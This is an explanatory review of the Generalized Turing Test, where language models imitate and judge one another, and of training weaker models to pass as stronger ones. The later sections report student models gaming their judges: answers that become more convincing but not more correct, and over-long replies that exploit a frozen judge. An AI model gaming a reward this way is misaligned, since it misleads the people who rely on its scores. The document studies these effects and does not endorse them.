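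The later theorem replaces these consultations with γ. This has to be a separate assumption because B ≥ C shows only that B can answer questions as C would, not that B would ask C's questions or reach C's verdicts. Since γ must hold across all possible conversations, it is as hard to verify as statistical imitation, although it covers fewer of an agent's activities.

The paper does not claim that present language models meet the theorem's assumptions. Nobody designed or trained the models to start an inner imitation game, and an early version of the paper reported that none did so in the experiments. If ζ is zero, the theorem gives no bound. The theorem identifies conditions under which imitation results would form a ranking, but gives no reason to expect one from today's models.

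### Letting a third party judge

In the universal version of the test, a fixed third agent, J, judges every pair, so an agent like the hypothetical B can no longer spoil the comparison by judging badly. This makes the test more like the one used in cryptography.

It does not guarantee transitivity, because an agent behaves differently when it imitates a different target. J may be unable to tell A's imitation of B from the real B, but if J never asked for an imitation of C, it has no information about how well A would imitate C. The paper therefore assumes that when J is trying to recognise B, it uses the procedure by which it would recognise C with probability at least ζ. This includes asking its partner to imitate C. As before, A must also imitate C at least as well directly as it does while pretending to be B.

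Suppose A passes for B at threshold α in J's judgement, and B passes for C at threshold β. The proof then shows that A passes for C at the threshold

ε = ½ (1/ζ − 1) + α/ζ + β.

(In its first version, the paper's statement of the theorem had ζα − β in place of the last two terms. That cannot be right, since the bound would become tighter as B became a worse imitator.)

There is no γ, because the judge never changes. With α = 0.01 and β = 0.02, the bound is about 0.035 at ζ = 0.99 and 0.087 at ζ = 0.9. At ζ = 0.5 it is 0.54, which is uninformative. Even if both imitations were perfect, the bound would be useful only if ζ exceeded one half.

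This is because the proof includes no assumption about how well J does in conversations where it does not use the procedure for C. J could be wrong in all of them, and those errors could offset a great deal of success elsewhere. If we add the main theorem's assumption that J does at least as well as chance in those conversations, the same calculation gives α/ζ + β, which is only 0.07 at ζ = 0.2. Without this assumption, the theorem applies only to a rather odd judge that is told to recognise B but nearly always tests its partner as if it were looking for C.

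A transitive relation can also be useless as a ranking. If the third party J answers "no" to everyone, its advantage is always zero and all agents rank equally. If J recognises every imitation, no agent passes for any other, so there is no order among them. Both relations are transitive. For a useful ranking, J must therefore be able to catch some imitations but not all of them.

### Turing scores

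When pairwise results do not form a ranking, one can still give each agent a number by averaging over a fixed group. The paper defines three such numbers for an agent A:

- The fooling score, F, is the average rate at which the other agents accept A's imitations of them.
- The distinguishing score, D, is A's average rate of correct answers as judge when the others imitate it. Half of the weight goes to recognising other As and half to rejecting imitations.
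- The Turing score, T, is the average of F and D.

T is A's probability of success if we pick another agent at random and toss a coin to decide which of the two judges. With a third-party judge, the agents don't judge, so the paper replaces D with resistance to imitation, the rate at which the judge rejects the other agents' attempts to pass for A.

Scores always produce an order because numbers are transitive, but that order may not agree with the comparator. No agent fools the invented agent B, so imitating B gets a fooling rate of zero, even though every agent passes the GTT against it. The following table gives the scores of the three invented agents, with two more copies of A added to the group in the last column.

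| Agent | F | D | T, three agents | T, with two more copies of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (says only "hello") | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| B (always answers "not me") | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.56 |
| C (able conversationalist) | 0.25 | 0.74 | 0.49 | 0.62 |

The averages put A at the bottom, which is sensible. But B leads C in the group of three, and C leads B in the group of five, though neither agent has changed. C gains from the added copies because it catches their imitations every time and fools them half the time. B's high score came largely from imitating C, which counts for less in the larger group. Adding copies of a program that says "hello" can therefore reverse the order of two agents, so their order depends partly on who else is in the group.

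Marris, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Deviation Ratings*, call a rating clone-invariant if adding a copy of an existing entrant leaves every rating unchanged. They point out that neither a plain average over opponents nor Elo, which rates chess players from their wins and losses, has this property. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) measured the effect in a simulation by adding eight near-copies to a group of eight agents and then ranking only the original eight. Ranking errors generally rose, especially for the top three places.

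When scores depend on which agents are in the group, this also affects what developers have reason to build. *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Liu, Gemp and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulation in which each new model improved in whichever way raised its Elo rating most. The models increasingly specialised in skills that happened to be common among the test questions, at the expense of other skills. Something similar could happen with Turing scores if six of nine agents came from one company. Learning that company's style would raise a model's fooling score more than learning to imitate the other three agents, even if those three were more capable.

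Averaging over many opponents is nevertheless better than relying on one. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) studied language models that judge which of two answers is better, a different task from recognising an imitation. Such a judge may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. In four trios of models, the preferences of GPT-4-Turbo, a model from 2023, were circular on 4% to 8% of instructions, and those of the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo on 21% to 23%. Averaged over all instructions, GPT-4-Turbo's preferences among 20 models contained no cycles, but the ranking still depended on which model served as the common opponent. Comparing every model with every other raised the rank correlation with a ranking based on human votes from 95.0% to 96.4%.

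Weighting opponents unequally, as Marris and colleagues do, may also improve the average. They treat the evaluation as a game and look for an equilibrium, a mixture of choices from which no player would gain by switching. An entrant's rating depends on how much a player would lose by switching to that entrant. Copies then have no effect on anyone's rating. Applied to imitation results, such a method would stop the extra "hello" programs from reversing the order of B and C. A new agent that was not a copy could still reverse it, so an agent's score would still depend on which other agents were in the group.

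## What happened when nine language models tried to pass as one another

Only an experiment can reveal whether the imitation results of real language models form a sensible ranking. Mitropolsky and colleagues ran one with nine models that were current in the spring of 2026. Four came from large American companies: Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 from Anthropic, GPT-5.4 from OpenAI and Gemini 3.1 Pro from Google. The others were Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V3.2, Mistral Large and two small models, Qwen3 32B and Ministral 8B. (The numbers in the last two names give the model's size in billions of parameters, the values that training adjusts.)

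Each of the nine models imitates every other and is also paired with itself, which gives 81 combinations. The paper's first version had ten trials of each combination. The revised version has 2,160 trials: 40 for each of the nine combinations among Opus, GPT-5.4 and Gemini, and 25 for each of the other 72.

The judge could ask any question, and the imitator was told its target's name and the judge's aim. A conversation could last up to 40 turns. The researchers left every setting at its default, including how long a model reasons before replying, so some models might have done better with other settings.

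### The scores

These scores come from the first version of the paper. F is the fooling score, D is the distinguishing score, and T is their average. The last column gives T when the imitator could question a specimen of its target beforehand.

| Model | F | D | T | T with a specimen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
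| GPT-5.4 | 0.91 | 0.53 | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.70 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Mistral Large | 0.56 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.34 | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.37 |

This order is close to three outside rankings: the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks; LiveBench, a benchmark designed to keep its questions out of training data; and Arena, where people vote between pairs of answers. In all three, the Gemini, GPT and Claude models are near the top and the smaller models are lower. The agreement is striking because no one had trained the models for the imitation game or given the judges any set questions.

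The measure is also fairly coarse. The nine models differ so much in strength that even a rough measure could put them in roughly the right order. The scores cannot reliably rank models of similar strength, because a model's ten conversations with itself count for half of its distinguishing score. If one of those ten verdicts had been different, T would have changed by 0.025, which is twice the gap between Opus and GPT-5.4.

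A judge that guessed would get a distinguishing score of about 0.5, and only Gemini, Opus and Sonnet scored clearly above that. Five other judges scored within 0.04 of it, and Mistral Large scored worse than guessing. It was therefore much easier to pass against one of those six than against Gemini.

### How Opus and GPT-5.4 judged each other

GPT-5.4 had the best fooling score by a wide margin but was a poor judge. Its results with Opus in the larger experiment show how this combination affects the comparator.

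When Opus was the judge, it accepted other instances of Opus in 39 of 40 conversations and GPT-5.4's imitations in all 40. Its advantage was

*d*(GPT-5.4, Opus) = ½ (0.975 − 1) ≈ −0.01,

so GPT-5.4 passes even at a threshold of zero. The minus sign comes from a single conversation and has no significance. Opus simply could not tell the difference.

With the roles exchanged, GPT-5.4 rejected Opus's imitation in 39 of 40 conversations, which looks like excellent detection. But it recognised itself in only 7 of 39. Its advantage was therefore

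*d*(Opus, GPT-5.4) = ½ (0.179 − 0.025) ≈ 0.08.

Opus also passes at ε = 0.10, so the two models count as equally intelligent, but it fails at ε = 0.05, where GPT-5.4 counts as strictly more intelligent. Opus almost never persuaded GPT-5.4, and it came close to passing only because genuine instances of GPT-5.4 did nearly as badly.

GPT-5.4 accepts other instances of itself as its own kind in about 18% of conversations. Its advantage in detecting an imitator therefore cannot exceed half of that, or 0.09, however bad the imitation is. At ε = 0.10, any agent would pass against it, even a program that only says "hello".

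This makes GPT-5.4 a real counterpart to the invented judge that answers "not me" to everyone, and it breaks chains in the same way. At ε = 0.10, Qwen3 32B passes against GPT-5.4, as every model does, and GPT-5.4 passes against Opus. But Qwen fails badly against Opus, which caught its imitation in 24 of 25 conversations, giving an advantage of about 0.47.

Across all nine models at ε = 0, just under 60% of such two-step chains were transitive. Whether that is high depends on how many pairs passed in total, because if half of all pairs passed at random, about half of the chains would be transitive by chance. Some of the failures are probably due to chance too, since passing at a threshold of zero depends on the sign of the measured advantage, and with 25 trials on each side that measurement can easily be off by 0.05. The GPT-5.4 example is not one of these chance failures, and more trials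 would confirm it.

### More rounds and a first meeting with the target

Extra rounds helped good judges a lot in a separate experiment, where the researchers fixed the number of rounds in advance. Opus caught Gemini's imitation 40% of the time after one round and 90% of the time after three or more. Gemini's rate of catching Opus's imitation rose from 20% to between 70% and 80% within three to five rounds. Ministral 8B accepted Gemini's imitation almost every time, however many rounds it had.

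In the main experiment, where Opus could stop at any point, it detected Gemini in only 22 of 40 conversations, possibly because it often decided too early. Small samples could also account for part of the difference.

More rounds give a judge more chances to set a hard problem, but they also expose more of the imitator's habits. *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?* (2026) measured this exposure with a simple statistical classifier that predicted from a reply's wording which model had written it. The classifier was right for 59% of second-turn replies and 85% of fourth-turn replies. Claude was the exception, as its wording was already highly distinctive in the second turn. A judge could therefore become more accurate over several rounds without learning anything about its partner's ability.

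Meeting a specimen first did not help the imitators on average. The nine models' mean fooling score was 63% without a specimen and 61% with one, and Ministral 8B's score fell from 34% to 19%. Results for individual pairs changed a lot, however. When the researchers controlled the number of questions, Gemini fooled Opus every time after asking a specimen just one, while Opus imitated Gemini best after asking five and less well with fewer or more.

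The researchers read ten transcripts from pairs in which seeing a specimen conversation had made the imitation worse. The imitator tended to reduce the conversation to a checklist or a slogan, and then produced a caricature. A more able imitator would identify which features of a single conversation were typical of its target, so the task does require some ability, but that ability is skill at impersonation.

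### The same imitators before different judges

The researchers also tried the universal version of the test, in which a third model judges. They used Opus, Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen as judges, with GPT-5.4 as an additional imitator and target, and ran ten trials for each arrangement.

Opus was the only judge that separated good imitators from poor ones well. With Opus as judge, GPT-5.4 scored 0.77 on a combined measure of fooling the judge and resisting imitation, Gemini scored 0.65, DeepSeek 0.30 and Qwen 0.29. DeepSeek accepted between 83% and 96% of each model's imitations. Gemini rejected nearly all imitations, and every model scored between 0.48 and 0.52.

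Gemini's failure is surprising because it had the best distinguishing score in the main experiment. Recognising the same model is apparently a different skill from recognising other models. The choice of judge also changed the ranking. Opus came first of four when DeepSeek or Gemini judged and last when Qwen did. Using an able judge therefore matters as much as using the same judge throughout, and choosing one requires some idea of which models are able before the test begins.

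### What the judges asked

Of the conversations that the researchers classified, 88.5% contained a question about style or identity, and 62.6% contained one of substance, such as a problem in mathematics, science or coding. While 55.4% contained both kinds, a third contained only questions about style or identity, and about 7% only questions of substance. An earlier count of individual questions was more lopsided, with 41.8% about identity, style and similar signatures and 18.6% about substance.

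In one transcript, Opus asked its partner, which was Gemini, whether it was performing "Claude-ness" more than it normally would. Gemini admitted that it was and criticised one of its own earlier answers as theatrical. Opus remarked that the reply was suspiciously well judged, then accepted it. In another conversation, Gemini suggested that its partner might be an Anthropic model instructed to pose as Gemini. The partner was Opus, and it confessed. Opus failed in that conversation because it dropped the pretence, which has little to do with how capable it is. A model whose training discourages false claims about itself may be at a disadvantage in this game.

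### The test without style

The researchers got their most informative result from a further run, in which they changed the judge's instructions. The judge could no longer ask about its partner's identity, maker, hidden instructions or training. It had to ignore tone, length, formatting, punctuation, favourite phrases and the wording of refusals, and set at least one substantive task before deciding. If the ordinary test mainly measures ability, these changes should have made little difference to a judge as capable as Opus.

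The difference was large. In the table, the advantages in the ordinary test use Opus's measured rate of accepting itself, 39 in 40, while those in the last column use an assumed rate of 100%.

| Model imitating Opus | Caught, ordinary test | Caught, style forbidden | *d*, ordinary test | *d*, style forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 22 of 40 | 1 of 25 | 0.26 | 0.02 |
| Qwen3 32B | 24 of 25 | 7 of 25 | 0.47 | 0.14 |

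The figures for Qwen are the more troubling. It is a small model, far below Opus on every outside ranking, and Opus had caught it almost without fail. With style forbidden, Opus accepted it in 18 conversations out of 25, so

*d*(Qwen, Opus) = ½ (1 − 0.72) = 0.14.

At ε = 0.15, Qwen passes and therefore ranks level with Opus or above it.

Qwen's exact position is uncertain because there were only 25 conversations. Opus's true rate of catching it could plausibly be anywhere from 14% to 48%, which would put the advantage between 0.07 and 0.24. But chance cannot explain why Opus caught Qwen 24 times in 25 in the ordinary test and only 7 times in 25 under the new instructions. Most of Opus's success against Qwen in the ordinary test depended on cues that the new instructions ruled out.

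Even so, Opus can solve many problems that Qwen can't, as their different benchmark scores show. Opus either did not set such problems or did not count the wrong answers against its partner. One easy sum was enough to satisfy the instruction to test something of substance, and a correct answer to it would not distinguish Qwen from another Opus.

The researchers therefore tried a third set of instructions, which kept the ban on style but told the judge to ask the toughest questions that it could still solve or check and that would expose an imitator. Detection partly recovered, so poor choice of questions was evidently one cause of the failure. A good question here is one that the judge answers reliably and the imitator does not, so the judge has to estimate both its own abilities and its partner's. Opus may not have been able to do this very well, even when told to try. These runs were also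 small and covered only selected pairs, so they don't show how the whole ranking would look without style.

### Whether language models recognise their own writing

GPT-5.4 often rejected itself, which raises a more basic doubt about whether a model has any information about what its own replies are like. The test makes sense only if it does. Researchers have studied this separately, mostly by showing a model a finished text and asking whether the model wrote it.

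Early results conflicted on whether language models can recognise their own output. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) found that models had some ability to tell their own output from that of people and other models, and tended to prefer their own. *Self-Recognition in Language Models* (2024) had models invent "security questions" and then pick out their own answers. The Claude Opus of that time chose its own answer over GPT-3.5's about 88% of the time, while GPT-3.5 chose its own over Opus's only about 30% of the time. Both models therefore usually picked Opus's answer, as they would if each had simply chosen the better one.

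A year later, Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thyself?*, asked ten models which of the ten had written a text. The models were right between 10% and 11% of the time, about the same as the 10% expected from guessing. For texts of about 500 words, 97.7% of their answers named a GPT or Claude model, although those families had written only 40% of the texts. When asked only whether it had written a text itself, GPT-5 almost always said no. It explained in its recorded reasoning that claiming authorship without certainty was not a good idea. GPT-5.4 may have rejected its own kind for the same reason, in which case its low distinguishing score was due to caution rather than a lack of intelligence.

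St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, traced much of the disagreement to how researchers asked the question. Models did better when they compared two texts side by side than when they judged one alone, and results also varied with the subject of the text. Across all formats, models tended to claim good writing as their own. They recognised their text almost perfectly when the alternative came from a much weaker model, but did worse than chance when it came from a stronger one. In side-by-side comparisons, the text a model picked as its own was usually the one it picked as better. Models also showed some real recognition, as 21 of 23 judges in one format had an estimated accuracy above one half when the other author was equally strong.

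A judge in the Generalized Turing Test that follows this rule of thumb will accept strong imitators and reject weak ones, whether or not they resemble the judge. The results would then reflect how highly the judge rates the replies, which might explain part of the agreement with Arena, where people vote for the answer they prefer.

Some models do show signs of recognising their own writing that don't depend on its quality. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) measured how uncertain a model is about each next word as it reads a text. All five models in its main comparison were least uncertain when reading their own writing. The effect was absent in models of about 2 billion parameters and largest at about 70 billion. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) reported that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct can very accurately distinguish its own text from that of people and other models after a sentence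 or two. Models with only their initial training on large amounts of text could not.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that a model may also recognise its own output by comparing it with what it had intended to write. This would not help the judge in an imitation game, because the judge never intended to write its partner's replies, even if the partner is a perfect copy.

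*Strangers to Themselves* (September 2026) described self-recognition in language models as still contested, but noted that trained classifiers attribute text to the right model with high accuracy. The text therefore contains the information needed to identify its source, even when a model fails to use it to recognise its own writing.

The newest models use it much better. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, November 2026) tested whether five models could identify the source of stories, news articles and opinion pieces by 34 models without a list of candidates. Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon named the right company for about 98% or more of the texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol did so for only 59%. The models' explanations describe a recognisable style for each company. GPT hedges, often uses aphorisms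 and leaves out the comma before "and" in a list. Claude has a dry wit and puts spaces around its dashes. Gemini uses many adjectives and mixes straight and curly quotation marks.

Fable 5.2 named the exact model for only one of 1,792 texts by models released in 2026, and usually named an older model from the same company instead. The models that wrote these texts were not trying to disguise themselves, so the figures don't predict how well the same judges would detect an imitator. They do suggest that if the nine-model experiment were repeated with current judges, the judges would clearly distinguish companies by style but might hardly distinguish two recent models from the same company.

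### Ability or role-play

The agreement between Turing scores and benchmarks has two plausible explanations. The imitation game may measure general ability, as its inventors hope. Or more capable models may also be better at imitation and have learned more about one another's style, so the scores correlate with benchmarks without measuring the same thing.

The agreement itself does little to decide between them, because capable models are better at a great many things. Desai and colleagues also tested how well models tell human writing and ideas from a machine's. Across 61 models, accuracy at this had a correlation of 0.94 with a general index of capability. Nobody would propose spotting machine-written prose as a definition of intelligence, yet it would rank models about as convincingly as the Turing score does. (Some skills do behave differently: success at passing as human hardly tracks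 benchmark scores.)

The style-control result strongly supports the explanation based on role-play and knowledge of style. This was the only part of the experiment that removed one of the two explanations, and the effect that remained was small. Even with style forbidden, Opus caught Qwen seven times and Gemini once, the order expected if ability mattered. This is weak evidence, because a difference that large would arise by chance about one time in twenty. The partial recovery with harder questions also suggests that ability played a part.

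Mitropolsky and colleagues expect imitators to master surface behaviour, which would force judges to ask more searching questions. The experiment gives some reason to think that judges can improve if told how, but no reason to think they will do so unprompted, since judges can win easily by looking at style as long as imitators leave traces of their own style.

Telling a judge to ignore style is also an imperfect control, because a model may not be able to disregard what it has read. A cleaner experiment would have a separate program rewrite every reply, from both genuine targets and imitators, in the same plain style before the judge sees it. If Gemini still fooled Opus much more often than Qwen did over several hundred conversations, that would be far stronger evidence of ability than any agreement with a leaderboard.

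## Whether learning to pass as a stronger model makes a weaker one more able

The nine-model experiment tested models as their developers had released them, so it could show only that ability and success at imitation tend to go together. A more direct check is to train a weak model, rewarding it only for passing as a stronger one. If the stronger model recognises itself purely by style, the weak model will pick up the style and stay as weak, but if ability also matters, it will have to get better at the tasks themselves. Mitropolsky and colleagues suggested using the Generalized Turing Test for training, and *Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* (2026), released in October, reports an experiment of this kind.

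### Training a student to pass as its teacher

The experiment uses a much simpler form of the test. The judge sees one question from a fixed set and one answer, and has to decide whether the answer is its own, without holding a conversation or choosing the question. A program can check every answer, so the researchers could measure whether the imitator became more able as well as more convincing.

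The imitator, or student, was Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model with about 1.5 billion parameters. DeepSeek V4 Flash, the teacher, was both the target and the judge. The researchers trained a separate copy of the student on each of four kinds of task: multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, school mathematics problems, short Python programs and database queries. Training repeated four steps:

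1. The student writes four answers to the same question.
2. The teacher reads each answer separately and replies 1 if it thinks the answer is its own, or 0 if not. The researchers record the probability that it gives to replying 1.
3. The logarithm of that probability is the answer's reward.
4. An adjustment to the student's parameters makes answers with above-average rewards more likely in future and the others less likely.

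This is reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores for its own attempts. A penalty keeps the student close to the original model. Training made two passes through 1,000 questions, and the student was never shown a correct answer or an answer by the teacher.

Because the reward is logarithmic, doubling the probability always adds the same amount to it. Going from 1% to 2% counts as much as going from 40% to 80%, so even a small improvement to a poor answer is rewarded. In a short pilot on mathematics and programming, this reward produced an average gain of 13.3 percentage points, compared with 7.3 for a yes-or-no verdict.

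### The gains in accuracy

The student became more convincing in all twelve training runs, three for each task. Its accuracy on new questions also rose in all twelve, by an average of 12.4 points for commonsense questions, 13.0 for mathematics, 5.4 for programming and 11.9 for database queries. These gains closed between a fifth and a half of the gap to the teacher.

For comparison, the researchers trained other copies of the student with three methods that rely more directly on correct answers: rewarding answers the teacher judged correct, training on the teacher's own answers, and rewarding answers the checking program accepted. The table gives the percentage of new questions each model answered correctly.

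| Task | Teacher | Student before training | Passing as the teacher | Teacher's verdict on correctness | Teacher's answers | Checking program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense | 83.7 | 57.9 | 70.3 | 71.7 | 71.3 | 69.0 |
| Mathematics | 96.3 | 55.7 | 68.8 | 68.9 | 68.6 | 71.9 |
| Programming | 67.1 | 38.8 | 44.3 | 45.7 | 41.6 | 47.0 |
| Database queries | 78.2 | 47.9 | 59.8 | 40.6 | 61.6 | 59.0 |

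Learning to pass as the teacher came within 3.1 points of the best method on every task. Repeated runs of the same method often differed from each other as much as the methods did, so the table doesn't establish a ranking. The 40.6% for database queries includes one run that scored zero because the student wrapped nearly every query in text that the checking program rejected.

The result is more surprising given how the untrained student would have done in the test itself. In mathematics, the teacher assigned an average probability of 43% to its own answers and 32% to the student's. The distinguishing advantage was therefore ½ (0.43 − 0.32), or about 0.06. At a threshold of 0.10, the student would have counted as at least as intelligent as a teacher that solved 41 percentage points more of the problems. The probabilities still held enough information for training, which only requires ranking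 four answers to the same question.

### What the teacher's verdicts depend on

To separate correctness from format, the researchers took 100 correct answers for each task and edited them in two ways. One edit introduced an error while changing as little as possible, such as replacing a final answer of 796 with 797 or a plus sign in a program with a minus. The other added a line such as "Candidate response" above the answer but left the answer itself correct.

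The errors affected the teacher's probability much more than the extra line did. They typically divided it by about 3.5 in commonsense questions, 12 in mathematics, 17 in programming and 72 in database queries, while the extra line changed it by a factor of about two.

These edits are a fairly weak test of style, because adding one line changes much less than a model's whole manner of writing. Some of the errors were also conspicuous. An answer of 797 contradicts the working above it, which still leads to 796, and 30 of the 100 faulty database queries had an added instruction to return no results. The teacher could have rejected these as odd without solving the problem. A separate analysis of the training answers accounted for 22 surface features, such as length and layout, and still found that correct answers earned higher rewards. The remaining correlation between correctness and reward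 was 0.16 in commonsense questions and between 0.28 and 0.40 in the other tasks.

The reward also favoured programs that were partly right. In 951 of 2,000 groups of four programs, every program failed, so the student could learn nothing from a checking program that gives 1 for success and 0 for failure. But in 259 of these groups, some programs passed more of the individual checks than others. When two such programs were compared, the one that passed more earned the higher reward 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This may help explain why training the student to pass as the teacher worked about as well as training it on verified correctness.

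The teacher may have been judging correctness rather than recognising its own answers. When the researchers asked it whether the same answers were correct, the probabilities it gave had a rank correlation of 0.57 to 0.89, depending on the task, with those it gave for the answers being its own. It did badly when they showed it one of its own answers beside one of the student's and asked which was its own. On commonsense questions, it gave the student's answer a 73% probability of being the teacher's when that answer came first and 10% when it came second.

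This fits the finding of St. Amand and colleagues that models tend to claim good writing as their own. A supporter of the criterion can reply that a judge which recognises itself by its correct answers is checking ability, as the argument for the test requires. But then the training works because the teacher can tell good answers from bad, and one could ask the teacher directly which answers are good. The table contains no evidence that asking about authorship instead makes the student more able.

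The study also lacks a comparison with random rewards, which matters because random rewards alone can raise the scores of this family of models. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of such training, random rewards raised the score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on one mathematics benchmark by 21.4 points, while correct rewards raised it by 29.1. Models from other families gained little from random rewards or got worse. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes the effect mainly to benchmark problems in the model's earlier training data, and found only small, unstable gains from random rewards on newly created problems.

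The student in the October study belongs to the same Qwen2.5 family, and the test questions came from public benchmarks. Since correct answers did earn higher rewards, the teacher's verdicts probably contributed to the gains. To find out how much, one could repeat the training with the same rewards shuffled among the four answers.

### More convincing without being more correct

The researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-5 Mini as the teacher, using one run per task. OpenAI does not release this model's probabilities, so they queried it ten times about each answer and used the logarithm of (*m* + 1)/12 as the reward, where *m* is the number of times it accepted the answer as its own. The student's accuracy rose by 13.3 points on commonsense questions, 6.9 on programming and 15.6 on database queries. In mathematics it fell from 55.7% to 33.1%, even though GPT-5 Mini's acceptance rate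 rose from 85% to 88%.

The researchers give two reasons. GPT-5 Mini was already identifying 85% of the student's answers as its own at the start, so the reward had little room to improve them. The student also began to write its final answers in LaTeX, a notation for typesetting mathematics, which the checking program did not accept. Some answers marked wrong may therefore have been right, and a simple format check might have prevented much of the fall. Still, the student got barely more than half of its answers right, so GPT-5 Mini must have been accepting many wrong ones.

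Wrong answers could also become more convincing in the main experiment. The teacher's average probability for wrong answers rose from 36–40% to 47–49% between the first and second pass through the database questions, while its average for correct answers stayed near 95%.

In a much more severe case, described in *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026), a small model answered school mathematics problems without reasoning at length, judged its own answers, and trained on its preferences. The share of its answers that it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%. A panel of three models from different families also accepted 55% of the wrong answers, even though all three had to agree to accept an answer.

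The possible damage depends on how often the student is wrong. If the student's accuracy is *a*, the judge's acceptance rate can exceed *a* by at most 1 − *a*, which happens when the judge accepts everything. At an accuracy of 20%, the limit is 80 points, and Zhou measured a gap of 74. When the model could reason before answering, its accuracy started at 84%, the limit was 16 points, and the gap was 9. A weak student imitating a strong teacher is therefore more exposed to this damage.

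An able judge doesn't remove the danger. Zhou's judge could solve 93% of the problems, yet it accepted 72% of the wrong answers even when told to recompute the result. When it had to write down its own answer before comparing, it accepted only about 1%. DeepSeek could not do this in the October study, because the researchers switched off its reasoning and limited its reply to a single character. Its verdicts remained useful over 8,000 answers, but a longer run might have exposed more of its weaknesses.

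Whom a student imitates also affects what it learns. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model to pass as particular people in chats with AI assistants and in discussions on Reddit. A larger model compared each imitation with what the person had written and judged which seemed more genuine. In early runs, the smaller model learned to write text that the larger one judged more genuine than the person's own, so the researchers capped the reward.

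Human judges later chose the trained model's chat messages over the real ones 57% of the time, and its Reddit comments 50% of the time. Greater general ability helped little with this task. GPT-5, without special training, hardly did better than the untrained small model, because its replies were long and cautious and sounded like an assistant's. The judge mostly rewards a person's manner and concerns when the target is a Reddit user, but it can reward correct answers when the target is a stronger model and the questions have right answers.

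In the October study, passing as another model tracked ability when the judge was much stronger than the imitator, the answers could be checked and the judge's verdicts favoured correct ones. The study therefore supports the criterion only under those conditions. Each copy of the student was trained and tested on one kind of question, so the study does not show that the criterion measures general intelligence. A student that had learned to write better database queries might have been no better at anything else.

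### Training the imitator and the judge together

If the judge never changes, the imitator has time to find the judge's weaknesses. Mitropolsky and colleagues therefore propose training both, so that the judge has to ask better questions as the imitations improve, and the imitator has to keep improving in response. Nobody has yet reported this kind of training with the full conversational test, but researchers have tried simpler versions.

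Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, trained small models to imitate GPT-5-Chat while a separate judge learned to tell the two apart. When the researchers froze the judge, the student began exploiting it after about 300 training steps, and its answers grew far too long. When the judge kept learning, training stayed stable for thousands of steps. The largest student, with 14 billion parameters, then scored 52.1 on a set of chat requests, up from 50.0 before training, while GPT-5-Chat scored 51.7. Another language model, GPT-4o, assigned these scores, so they show that the answers made a better impression on it, but not necessarily that they were more often correct.

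Training both creates a new problem, because the judge's standard changes whenever the student does. If the student stops making a certain mistake, the judge may lose the ability to recognise it, and the mistake can return. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues, 2026) reduced this problem by using the student's earlier answers for half of the judge's training examples. The student's results improved by one to two points, and the judge's accuracy fell below chance once during training instead of six times.

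*Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) provides better evidence about ability. It trained a single model both to write answers that resemble those of experts and to pick out the expert's answer from a pair. On a puzzle that requires combining four numbers to make 24, this method beat others that use no checking program by 13.7 points and nearly matched training with one. On harder mathematics, its lead was 8.2 points.

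A judge trained only to identify who wrote an answer may still rely on style. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) counters this by changing the judge's examples. Student reasoning that reaches the expert's answer counts as good, and expert reasoning with deliberately inserted errors counts as bad. The judge can then no longer use style alone to separate good from bad, but it is also no longer trained only to tell student from expert, because its examples now contain information about correctness.

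All these students had a better model or an expert to imitate. Mitropolsky also asked whether models could make themselves more intelligent without outside help. Imitation alone cannot start this process, because a model has nothing to learn from imitating an identical copy of itself. The pressure to improve would have to come from judging, where a model is rewarded for asking questions that only its own kind can answer. The judge could pose a hard mathematical problem or ask for a secret password, and would earn the same reward for either.

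## Whether being indistinguishable is enough for intelligence, or needed for it

Experiments can show whether success at imitation correlates with ability in particular models, but they cannot show whether a system that passed an imitation test perfectly would have to be intelligent, or whether an intelligent system would have to pass. Philosophers have argued about both questions since Turing's paper, mostly in relation to machines that imitate people.

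People still disagree about language models. Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, distinguishes people who think the models have passed Turing's test and show signs of thinking, people who think the models have passed but are not intelligent, and people who think the models have not passed. Agüera y Arcas accepts that the machines are intelligent. In the Long Now Foundation's *life intelligence consciousness*, he says this simply means recognising that there are now "computers you can have an interesting conversation with", a phrase he borrows from the anthropologist David Graeber.

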